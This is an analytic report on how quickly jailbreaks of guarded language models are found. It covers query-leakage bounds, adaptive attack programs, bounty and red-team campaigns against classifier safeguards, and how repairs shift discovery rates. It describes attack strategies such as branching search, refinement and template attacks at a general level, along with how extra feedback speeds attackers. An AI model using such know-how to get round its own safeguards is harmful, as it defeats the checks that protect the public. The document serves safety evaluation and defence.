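Each hint in the game carries about one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the same accounting to attacks on language models. Both work at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. In their set-up, an attacker wants to learn a hidden fact T, such as the text of a model's secret instructions, and each reply gives a signal Z. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much one reply reveals about T on average. They conclude that an attacker who accepts a probability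 ε of failing needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. For ε = 1/1,000, log₂(1/ε) is about 10, so the minimum is 10 queries at one bit per query, 100 at a tenth of a bit and 1,000 at a hundredth. The university's summary, MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), adds that if replies leak essentially nothing, the number of queries grows like 1/ε instead.

That contrast makes sense only if ε has a different meaning. Suppose a blind attacker succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000 on each try. The average wait is 1/p, or 1,000 tries. To reduce the risk of failure to ε = 1/1,000, the attacker needs ln(1/ε)/p, or about 6,900 tries. This number grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, even though the attacker learns nothing, but it grows like 1/p as the target gets rarer. If the target is one of 1/p equally likely possibilities, identifying it takes about log₂(1/p) bits.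 We should therefore compare 1/p tries without learning to about log₂(1/p)/I tries with learning, where I is the number of bits each reply leaks. If each reply leaks one bit, that is 1,000 tries against about 10.

A formula in the paper for a target with K possible values supports this reading. It gives a minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I queries, which is about 8.5 for K = 1,000, a 5% risk of failure (ε = 0.05) and one bit per query. The simpler formula fails for some yes-or-no targets. If one reply reveals the target, it carries one bit and a single query is enough however small ε is, but the simpler formula gives a minimum of ten.

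A little leakage doesn't always help the attacker much. With p = 1/1,000, the learning attacker gains nothing over the blind one until each reply leaks more than about 0.01 bits, which is roughly the information in a yes-or-no reply to a blind guess.

The theory assumes that the hidden fact stays fixed and that no query leaks more than a set amount of information. If the developer repairs the system or bans the attacker partway through, some of the information gathered so far becomes worthless. The proof that an attacker can come close to the minimum also assumes that they know how likely each reply would be if T were true or false. Attackers need these probabilities to weigh the evidence correctly, but in practice they have to guess them.

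Kaneko and Baldwin also tested the relationship on seven models, with attacks that sought jailbreaks, secret instructions or text that a model had been trained to forget. They varied how much the attacker could see and capped each attack at 2,000 queries. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw its probabilities for each word, and a few dozen when they saw its full written reasoning.

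For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries needed. When queries were plotted against leaked information on logarithmic axes, the slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, where −1 means exact inverse proportion. A program that ignored this information and merely reworded its request until something worked needed far more queries. Leaking more information helped it little, with slopes from −0.32 to +0.26.

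These are counts of queries to success, so they don't directly show how the discovery rate changes during a search. But if information accumulates steadily, as the theory assumes, the rate should rise, as it does in the guessing game.

MBZUAI suggests that developers treat leakage as a budget. A service that leaks 0.1 bits per query and allows 20 queries an hour leaks at most 2 bits an hour, so an attacker who needs 10 bits needs at least five hours. Testers who see a classifier's numerical score after every attempt learn more per query than outsiders who see only a refusal, so an hour of their testing is worth more than an hour of an outsider's.

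### Random failures and deliberate search

A 2022 experiment shows how far people can outdo random sampling. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. On ordinary story openings, the classifier cut the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, so random sampling would find one failure in about 33,000 continuations.

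Contractors who deliberately looked for failures needed about 20 minutes to find one. If they would have needed at least a minute without the filter, it lengthened their search at most about 20-fold. Further training on the kinds of failure they had found raised the time to 44 minutes, and from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors with a software tool. These times are averages over successive failures, so they can't be used to tell whether each contractor sped up or slowed down. They do show that a failure rate measured on random inputs is a poor guide to how long a deliberate search will take.

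### Automated attackers that adapt

Talokar and colleagues used an attack program that adapts within a conversation. For each harmful task, one AI model drew up a strategy and another pursued it in up to ten turns with the target, adjusting after every refusal or incomplete answer. If the strategy failed, the attacker tried another, up to ten in total. The 176 prompts covered 44 tasks in four versions each. Without hints about which software tools to use, the attacker eventually jailbroke Qwen3-Next on 83% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26%.

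They present the results as discovery curves, which show the share of prompts jailbroken by the time each successive strategy has been tried. A discovery curve is one minus the Kaplan–Meier survival curve. They also add up the curve's heights over the ten strategies. This total can distinguish systems that have the same final success rate but are jailbroken at different speeds. If half the prompts were jailbroken within ten strategies, the total would be 5 if all the jailbreaks came on the first strategy, but only 0.5 if they all came on the tenth.

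A separate score, which measures how much of each harmful task the target completed, suggests the discovery rate fell. Qwen3-Next's score was 67.8% after five strategies and 72.7% after ten. If the score were the share of prompts jailbroken, a constant discovery rate would have raised it to about 90%. For the other four models, the second five strategies added between 3.3 and 4.6 percentage points, also far less than a constant rate would produce. This evidence is indirect, because the score counts partly completed tasks and can level off for that reason alone.

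The attacker learns between turns within a strategy, but the curve counts strategies. A more skilful attacker would make each strategy more likely to work, which would raise the whole curve without necessarily changing its shape. A falling rate from one strategy to the next is therefore weak evidence about learning within a strategy.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a much larger test of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. Another AI model served as the attacker, and an attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was one. Two of the four types of attack used the target's replies to choose what to send next.

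| Type of attack | Uses replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | Yes | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Repeated refinement | Yes | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | Not run |
| One-shot rewording | No | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed templates | No | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

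Franco credits "adaptive/persuasion" attacks with 94% of the jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. Those shares include one-shot rewording, which gets no feedback. The two types of attack that use the model's replies account for 76% of the jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, where only two types of attack ran, branching search produced 53% of the jailbreaks.

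The rates per attempt also make the adaptive attacks look better than rates per prompt would, because one attempt can contain many prompts. Repeated refinement could send up to 96 prompts per attempt (12 rounds in 8 parallel streams), whereas a fixed template sends one. If the failed searches on Opus 4.8 used their full allowance, repeated refinement produced fewer than one jailbreak per 1,000 prompts, about half the rate of the fixed templates. Templates aren't necessarily the better choice for a request that is hard to jailbreak, since they might never work on it. We can't tell from the table alone how much of the adaptive attacks' advantage came from feedback and how much from extra tries.

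*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so the attacks they compare have different budgets. It argues for giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. A fair test of learning also needs a strong baseline attack that doesn't learn. Kaneko and Baldwin found a large advantage for adaptive attacks, but their baseline was a program that only reworded one request. Hughes and colleagues showed with Best-of-N that sampling many variants of a request can raise the success rate substantially without any feedback. The benefit of learning probably depends on how much information the replies contain and how varied the attempts made without feedback are.

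### Why the rate can fall while the attacker learns

Franco's branching search took up to three steps, and about half its successes came on the first (247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1). For Fable 5, the search broke 3.2% of the requests on the first step and an average of about 1.5% of those still unbroken on each of the next two. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 4.7% to about 2.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because the totals by step don't match the 393 and 685 jailbreaks that the judges confirmed, but a steady rate would have spread the successes almost evenly over the three steps.

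Franco infers that attackers get diminishing returns from more steps. This is right for the pool of requests, but it doesn't show that the attacker learned nothing, because differences in difficulty between requests could also produce diminishing returns.

Suppose an attacker works on 100 requests, of which 90 can never succeed. On the other ten, the chance of success rises with practice, from 50% on the first step to 60% on the second and 70% on the third. On average, the attacker breaks five requests on the first step, three on the second and 1.4 on the third. The success rate across all requests still unbroken therefore falls from 5.0% to 3.2% to 1.5%, even though the attacker's chance on each breakable request rises.

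To detect the learning, researchers would have to compare attackers with and without feedback on the same requests, using the same number of prompts. A developer who saw only the falling success rate might conclude that longer searches are pointless. But for an attacker working on a single request that can be jailbroken, the next step is more likely to succeed than any before it.

### Lower limits on the time to a jailbreak

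Researchers can predict the wait for each prompt separately instead of drawing one curve for a whole set of prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives a lower limit, a number of attempts that the true wait should usually reach or exceed. If the model's outputs are independent, the wait for each prompt follows a geometric distribution. For example, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the first success comes on the 11th attempt or later about 90% of the time, so 11 is a 90% lower limit, while the average wait is 100 attempts.

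*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) extended this line of work to conversations, where the geometric formula no longer applies because each turn depends on the ones before it. It uses DAPRO, a method for deciding how much testing each conversation gets. A follow-up, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), defines the wait as the number of interactions until the event happens, or infinity if it never does. The follow-up predicts upper limits on the wait instead of lower ones, for AI agents working on tasks such as software engineering, but the same approach can cover the wait until an agent behaves unsafely.

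A lower limit on the wait doesn't show whether the discovery rate rises, falls or stays flat. For example, an attacker might spend ten turns gathering information, with no chance of success, and then have a 50% chance on each later turn. The 90% lower limit is 11 turns, the same as for a memoryless attacker with a 1% chance per turn, but the average wait is 12 turns instead of 100. After the tenth turn, someone who assumed a constant 1% rate would expect success to take another 100 turns on average, when it would actually take two.

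These methods do help with searches that stop early. Continuing every run to the end takes a lot of compute, so Lotan and colleagues choose at random which ones to continue, with known probabilities. If they continue a quarter of the runs, each continued run that outlasts its predicted limit counts four times, to make up for the runs they stopped. The random choice avoids the bias that arises when human testers stop because they have run out of ideas.

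### Attackers that improve after the test

A red team's results depend on the attackers available at the time. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of attacker matters by testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 models, so that none would refuse to attack, and set them against 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

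An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two models' abilities changed. It was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and fell quickly as the target became more capable than the attacker.

The second half of that result implies that an attacker of fixed ability will do worse against each new model if models keep getting more capable, as Panfilov and colleagues forecast for human red teamers. That forecast is about future models. A model already on the market keeps the same abilities unless its developer updates it, while the attackers available to the public improve. By the same curve, the rate of finds against that model should rise with each stronger attacker, even if nobody learns anything during a single search. A limit of 3/T measured with last year's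 attacker therefore does not apply to this year's.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack, either. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can keep a system secure for longer, though most later Llama models lost that advantage. The curves cover only 25 tries, and an attacker who rarely succeeds within 25 tries may still succeed within thousands.

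Franco's results show how hard it is to separate a change in the target from a change in the attacker. One-shot rewording worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1. Between the two rounds of testing, Franco replaced the attacking model because it was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker might account for some of the increase.

The stronger attacker probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Branching search improved much less than one-shot rewording did, and its success on requests about child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker alone would not explain. Part of the overall difference in branching search arose because Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the branching searches that did get a reply, the success rates were closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for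 Fable 5.1. Franco writes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle how much the attacker contributed, but did not run that test.

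## Red-team campaigns and bounties: hours spent and jailbreaks found

A human campaign usually produces one total of hours and a few jailbreaks, sometimes none, while an automated experiment can produce thousands of waiting times in a day. The hours are often an estimate, and the number of jailbreaks found depends on how strictly the developer defines a jailbreak.

### The Constitutional Classifiers prototype

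The best-documented human search is the bounty on Anthropic's prototype Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. All entrants together submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 that were not applicable, attacked the wrong subject or had a newer version, which left 85.

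None of the 85 reports answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in full detail.

The table shows the estimated hours per find for three definitions of a find. The last row has no finds, so it shows the 95% lower confidence bound on the average wait for one.

| What counts as a find | Finds | Hours per find (mean estimate of 4,720 hours) | Hours per find (90% interval for the hours) |
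|---|---|---|---|
| Any applicable report | 85 | 56 | 38–87 |
| More than six of ten questions, at half detail | 9 | 524 | 360–824 |
| All ten questions, at half detail | 0 | at least 1,576 | at least 1,082–2,476 |

Jailbreaks look nine times as rare under the second definition as under the first. The uncertainty in the hours can't change the figures nearly as much. Several reports may also have used the same method, so none of these figures is a rate of finding new jailbreaks.

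Even the zero in the last row is debatable. One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count it because the classifier had worked. That is fair if they were testing the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the text, so anyone measuring how long the whole system held out should probably count one find.

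There are errors in the other direction too. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers exploited the grading rules and would have been much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest.

The result also depends on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports got past the safeguards on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. If the bounty had left out the hardest questions, the same people working the same hours might have found a universal jailbreak.

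### Turning usage logs into hours

Nobody timed the participants. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time worked from usage logs, counting a whole time slot if a participant sent at least one query in it. For example, queries at 10:05, 10:12 and 10:50 count as 30 minutes of work with ten-minute slots, 40 minutes with twenty-minute slots, and an hour with half-hour slots.

To choose the slot length, they surveyed participants partway through the programme and received 69 usable answers about hours worked. They picked the length that brought the total hours from the logs closest to the survey total, then applied it to everyone. They paid $50 for each answer, regardless of the hours reported.

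To test the estimate, they repeatedly fitted the slot length to 45 of the answers and used it to predict the total for the other 24. The usual resampling method gave intervals that were much too narrow. To capture the reported total 90% of the time, they had to use the middle 99.9% of the resampled estimates, which is why the published interval is so wide. Removing queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed changed the mean by less than 150 hours, so automated queries were not a big source of error.

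If participants exaggerated their hours, every slot is too long and the estimated discovery rate is too low. This would have little effect on a test of whether the rate changed, because it stretches everyone's time by roughly the same factor. Work that the logs miss, such as an evening spent reading about jailbreaks before sending a first query, is a bigger problem for that test. If people do most of their reading early on, the logs undercount the early hours, and the discovery rate will seem to fall faster than it did.

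### A week-long public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge on a demonstration version of the guarded model. The challenge had eight levels, each requiring participants to get the model to answer a forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

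HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000. One team found a universal jailbreak, another found what HackerOne calls a borderline-universal one, and two passed all the levels using several separate jailbreaks.

The rate is one find per 300,000 chats if only the universal jailbreak counts, one per 150,000 if the borderline case does too, and one per 75,000 if passing all eight levels counts as a find. The first figure is based on a single event, so its 95% interval runs from about one in 54,000 to one in 12 million.

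The discovery rate didn't necessarily rise between the two searches, even though the first found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours and the later challenge found one within eight days. The challenge had different questions, different participants and a different standard for passing. It probably also had different classifiers, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. HackerOne also reports chats rather than hours, so the two rates are in different units.

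### First-find times at the UK AI Security Institute

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) gave some of the times behind the institute's comparisons of models, but called time "a pretty rough metric".

For two models released six months apart, the times were about ten minutes and more than seven hours. However, the institute's team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes included no search for a new method, while the seven hours presumably included some. The 40-fold ratio is a fair measure of how much more time this team needed for the second model, but not of how much the discovery rate fell.

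On one model, the institute needed around five hours to find a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

Memoryless waits vary enough that such gaps can arise by luck. If two waits are exponential with the same mean, the chance that the longer is at least R times the shorter is 2/(1 + R).

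| Comparison | Times | Ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models six months apart | 10 minutes, over 7 hours | 42 | 5% |
| Other harms and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes, 5 hours | 30 | 6% |
| Different providers | 30 minutes, 5 hours | 10 | 18% |

This treats each time as a single wait. Davies gave round numbers that may sum up several attempts, in which case luck explains less of the differences between them. There are also good reasons to think the differences are real, since companies have put most of their effort into protecting a few subjects such as biology. Still, one wait is weak evidence about a rate. If a jailbreak took seven hours and the wait was memoryless, the average wait could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 276 hours.

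According to Davies, the institute's attackers have also developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders have made progress. The team that needed seven hours was therefore probably better than it had been six months earlier, when the same search might have taken it longer.

### What the Fable 5 testers searched

SecurityWeek reported 1,000 hours of bounty testing at the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Those hours came from a public bounty on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. A separate private bounty tested Fable 5 itself.

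Both bounties concerned cybersecurity, as did the other searches listed in the card.

| Searchers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | a jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
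| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days adapting one method, about five more on another | one hard task and several simpler ones, none universal |
| 10a Labs | the cyber classifiers | about 20 hours | none |

Anthropic inferred the hours from a count of about 100,000 attempts, which it believes correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours", or about 36 seconds per attempt. If the true figure were 300 hours, the upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks would be 0.01 per hour instead of 0.003. The limit per attempt, 0.00003, doesn't depend on the estimate of hours. Both limits apply to Opus 4.8 with near-copies of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thinks the two systems are similar but not identical, because part of the defence reads a model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model.

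The private bounty gives little information about whether Fable 5 was harder to break. In the public contest, one attempt in 50,000 produced a task-specific jailbreak. If a private submission was equivalent to a public attempt, 2,000 submissions would have had a 96% chance of producing no jailbreaks even if Fable 5 had been just as easy to break.

Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Participants couldn't connect programs directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and had up to 400 turns per run. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. On a strict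 count, though, every completed task that the safeguards were meant to block is a jailbreak found.

The UK AI Security Institute's result shows most clearly how the waiting time depends on the target. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several harmful steps. When Fable 5 was released, the jailbreak did not yet work reliably through a complete long task and the testers were still working on it, so the waiting time for that target is censored.

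The institute warned that these times were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. It spent some of the hours adapting its methods to long tasks, which it would not need to do again, so a second search of the same kind could be quicker even if the safeguards were just as strong.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. If that is an average, there would still be a good chance of an early break. For example, a memoryless wait with a mean of three days ends within the first day 28% of the time.

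### The Amazon report and the withdrawal

Within days of the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

In a second finding, researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June, three days after the release, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

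Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the finding was narrow. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new.

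Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It accepted that the method had bypassed the safeguards, but described the result as a borderline case inside a deliberate safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a replacement classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

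Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, but the tests on other models are good evidence that this particular output gave attackers little they didn't already have. The tests don't show how much further the method could have gone. More hours of testing could not have settled the dispute, because one side counted only universal jailbreaks and the other counted any method that makes the model do something its safeguards should block. Thousands of hours of searching had found no universal jailbreak, but a method of the broader kind was public within three days of release, and the institute's testers had found one before that.

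The Amazon finding can't be turned into a discovery rate either, because neither of Anthropic's two descriptions of it gives the researchers' search time. After release, anyone with an account could also search for jailbreaks, and nobody was adding up their hours.

### Later searches and a moving threshold

As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for either model. The second statement excludes less than the first, because a critical jailbreak on Anthropic's draft severity scale should be universal and also easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and a large gain over other tools. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might therefore not qualify as critical.

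A jailbreak's severity score also depends on what other models and tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By that rule, the Amazon finding would probably score zero too. A developer that records only severe jailbreaks could therefore see its discovery rate fall simply because competing models had improved.

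Policy changes have a similar effect. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked, so much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would not have counted as a jailbreak in September.

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy also allows. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model.

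| What counts as a find | Finds in 74 hours | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate break reported by the testers | 11 | 0.15 |
| A working exploit, with any model's help | 4 | 0.05 |
| A working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | 0 | at most 0.04 |
| A universal jailbreak | 0 | at most 0.04 |

For the third row, Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and it expects such models to do about as well unaided. One way to test this is to give the same testers the weaker model alone for another 74 hours, which would show how much Fable 5.1 had contributed.

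Two other searches of Fable 5.1 found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 200 queries, both of which had legitimate as well as harmful uses.

### Why the finds rarely test a constant rate

Testing whether the discovery rate is constant requires several waiting times, and most of these searches produced at most one. The institute's testers came closest to producing several with Fable 5, but their later successes extended the first jailbreak and weren't new discoveries.

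Large bounties could provide better evidence, because each participant is a separate search. With everyone's hours and the time of each person's first success, an analyst could draw a Kaplan–Meier curve and check whether the success rate changes over time. The logs from the prototype campaign contain most of the data needed, but Sharma and colleagues published only the total, not the individual times. Even with those times, a falling rate across all participants might reflect only differences in their skill.

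Participants also decide when to stop. In the prototype bounty, an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive to continue. People who make no progress lose interest. Anthropic converted the private Fable 5 bounty into paid hourly work partly because it was so difficult that participants might otherwise have left. Hourly pay keeps them searching for longer but gives them less reason to hurry, so hours from before and after the change may not be comparable.

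The target often changes during the search. The Trajectory Labs method that worked on a hard task began as an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards. The five days recorded for it cover only its adaptation to the launch version and exclude the time spent inventing it. Anthropic has also had the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test several successive versions of its safeguards. Adding up the hours spent on all the versions would combine the effects of the testers' growing experience and the developer's repairs.

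Campaigns also differ in how much feedback testers get. Participants in the prototype bounty knew how the system was built but did not see the scores of their answers. Testers who see a classifier's scores may improve faster than outsiders who see only refusals, so the two groups' search times can differ in the shape of their distribution as well as in length.

Finally, some discovered jailbreaks are recorded late or not at all. People who intend to misuse a jailbreak have no reason to report it, so the developer will learn of it only if its monitoring catches them. Honest testers may report a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, which leaves the public count lower than the developer's own. A bounty hunter may save a jailbreak for a contest that pays more, although waiting is risky if the prize goes to the first person to report it.

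Saving finds to report later can even make discovery look memoryless. Suppose someone finds four jailbreaks in a week and reports one a month, each after the developer has repaired the previous one. The developer sees four finds at regular intervals and no sign of a slowdown, although all four were found in the first week. If the reports then stop, the fourth repair will seem to have worked.

0DIN, a company that keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 before the withdrawal cut its testing short. These are 0DIN's own counts, and it sells security services. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful cyber answers. But if even one jailbreak in a catalogue works on a new model, the catalogue's owner can find it in the time it takes to try the whole list.

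## What happens after repairs: patched AI systems and long software records

A developer who repairs every reported jailbreak hopes the next one will take longer to find. In the Jelinski–Moranda model it does, on average, because each repair removes exactly one jailbreak from a finite set. A real repair may remove several jailbreaks at once, or it may block one version of a method and leave the others working, so the wait for the next find depends on how many jailbreaks the repair removed.

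### Four kinds of repair

Suppose again that a system has ten jailbreaks, each with a discovery rate of 0.01 per hour. The total rate is then 0.1 per hour, and the average wait for a discovery is ten hours. The jailbreaks form five pairs, and the two in each pair exploit the same weakness. Testers report one jailbreak, and the developer responds.

The narrowest successful repair removes only the reported jailbreak, which leaves nine jailbreaks and a total rate of 0.09. A broader repair fixes the underlying weakness, so it also removes the other jailbreak in its family, which nobody had found yet. That leaves eight and a total rate of 0.08.

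Some repairs block only the reported version of a method, so a slightly different version still works. A newcomer is then about as likely as before to find the method in some form, and the rate stays near 0.1.

A repair can also change the system so much that the search starts over. If the developer retrains the whole model, some old jailbreaks may stop working and new ones may appear. If the new version also has ten jailbreaks that are just as easy to find, the rate is 0.1 again, but it could just as well be higher or lower.

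| Effect of each repair | Finds per hour after one repair | Finds per hour after three | Average wait after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes one jailbreak | 0.09 | 0.07 | 14 hours |
| Removes a family of two | 0.08 | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| Leaves close variants | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 hours |
| Restarts the clock, with ten new jailbreaks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 hours |

These figures apply to someone who begins searching after the repairs. The tester who reported the jailbreak may succeed much sooner if a variant survives. If adapting the old method takes two hours on average, this tester's total rate is 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59 per hour, and their average wait is 1.7 hours. Judging by this tester's times alone, the system would seem six times easier to break after the repair, even though the repair changed nothing for a newcomer.

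The last two rows are identical, and either case would make discovery look memoryless from one repair to the next. Testers can tell the two cases apart by retrying the old methods with small changes. If the changed methods soon work, the repair was too narrow. If they fail and testers find unrelated methods at the old rate, the new version has weaknesses of its own.

Fixing whole families of attacks at once can save a great deal of testing. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) consider a tester who tries one of N attacks at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack just tried, the developer needs N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds on average to block them all, or about 519 rounds for 100 attacks. If the 100 attacks form ten families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, the same formula with N = 10 gives an average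 of about 29 rounds. The saving is smaller if testers rarely find some of the families.

### Rounds of repair on GPT-5.6

The most informative record of searches after repairs on a leading AI system is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes several rounds of testing before the GPT-5.6 family of models launched. The UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks during these rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to make the model less capable.

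By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. That forecast fits better with repairs that left close variants, or removed one jailbreak from a large family, than with a nearly exhausted supply. OpenAI does not describe how the jailbreaks from different rounds were related, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

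A find in every round also doesn't prove that the discovery rate stayed constant. Suppose the institute had 16 hours in each round, the average wait started at five hours, and each repair doubled it. The institute would still find a jailbreak in each of the first three rounds 42% of the time. Readers can't rule out such an improvement without the number of rounds and the time to each find, and OpenAI gives neither.

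The testers also had advantages that an outside attacker lacks. OpenAI let them read the exact wording of its policy and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks answers, and showed them in real time how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. They had presumably also learned from earlier rounds, since OpenAI writes that the private companies it hires for similar testing build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. In terms of the experiment proposed earlier, the later rounds had experienced searchers attacking a repaired target. There were no new searchers to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the repairs would have slowed a newcomer.

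OpenAI's automated search gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the jailbreak, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, it completed 83.0%, almost the same as without any jailbreak, so the drop was due to the safeguards. This is good evidence that the repair stopped the attack it was designed for, but it doesn't show how long the same search would need to find another.

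There is even less evidence for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The institute was unable to verify the update, so there is no second search time to compare with the first.

### The replacement classifier for Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 after its withdrawal had the narrower aim of stopping the method that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

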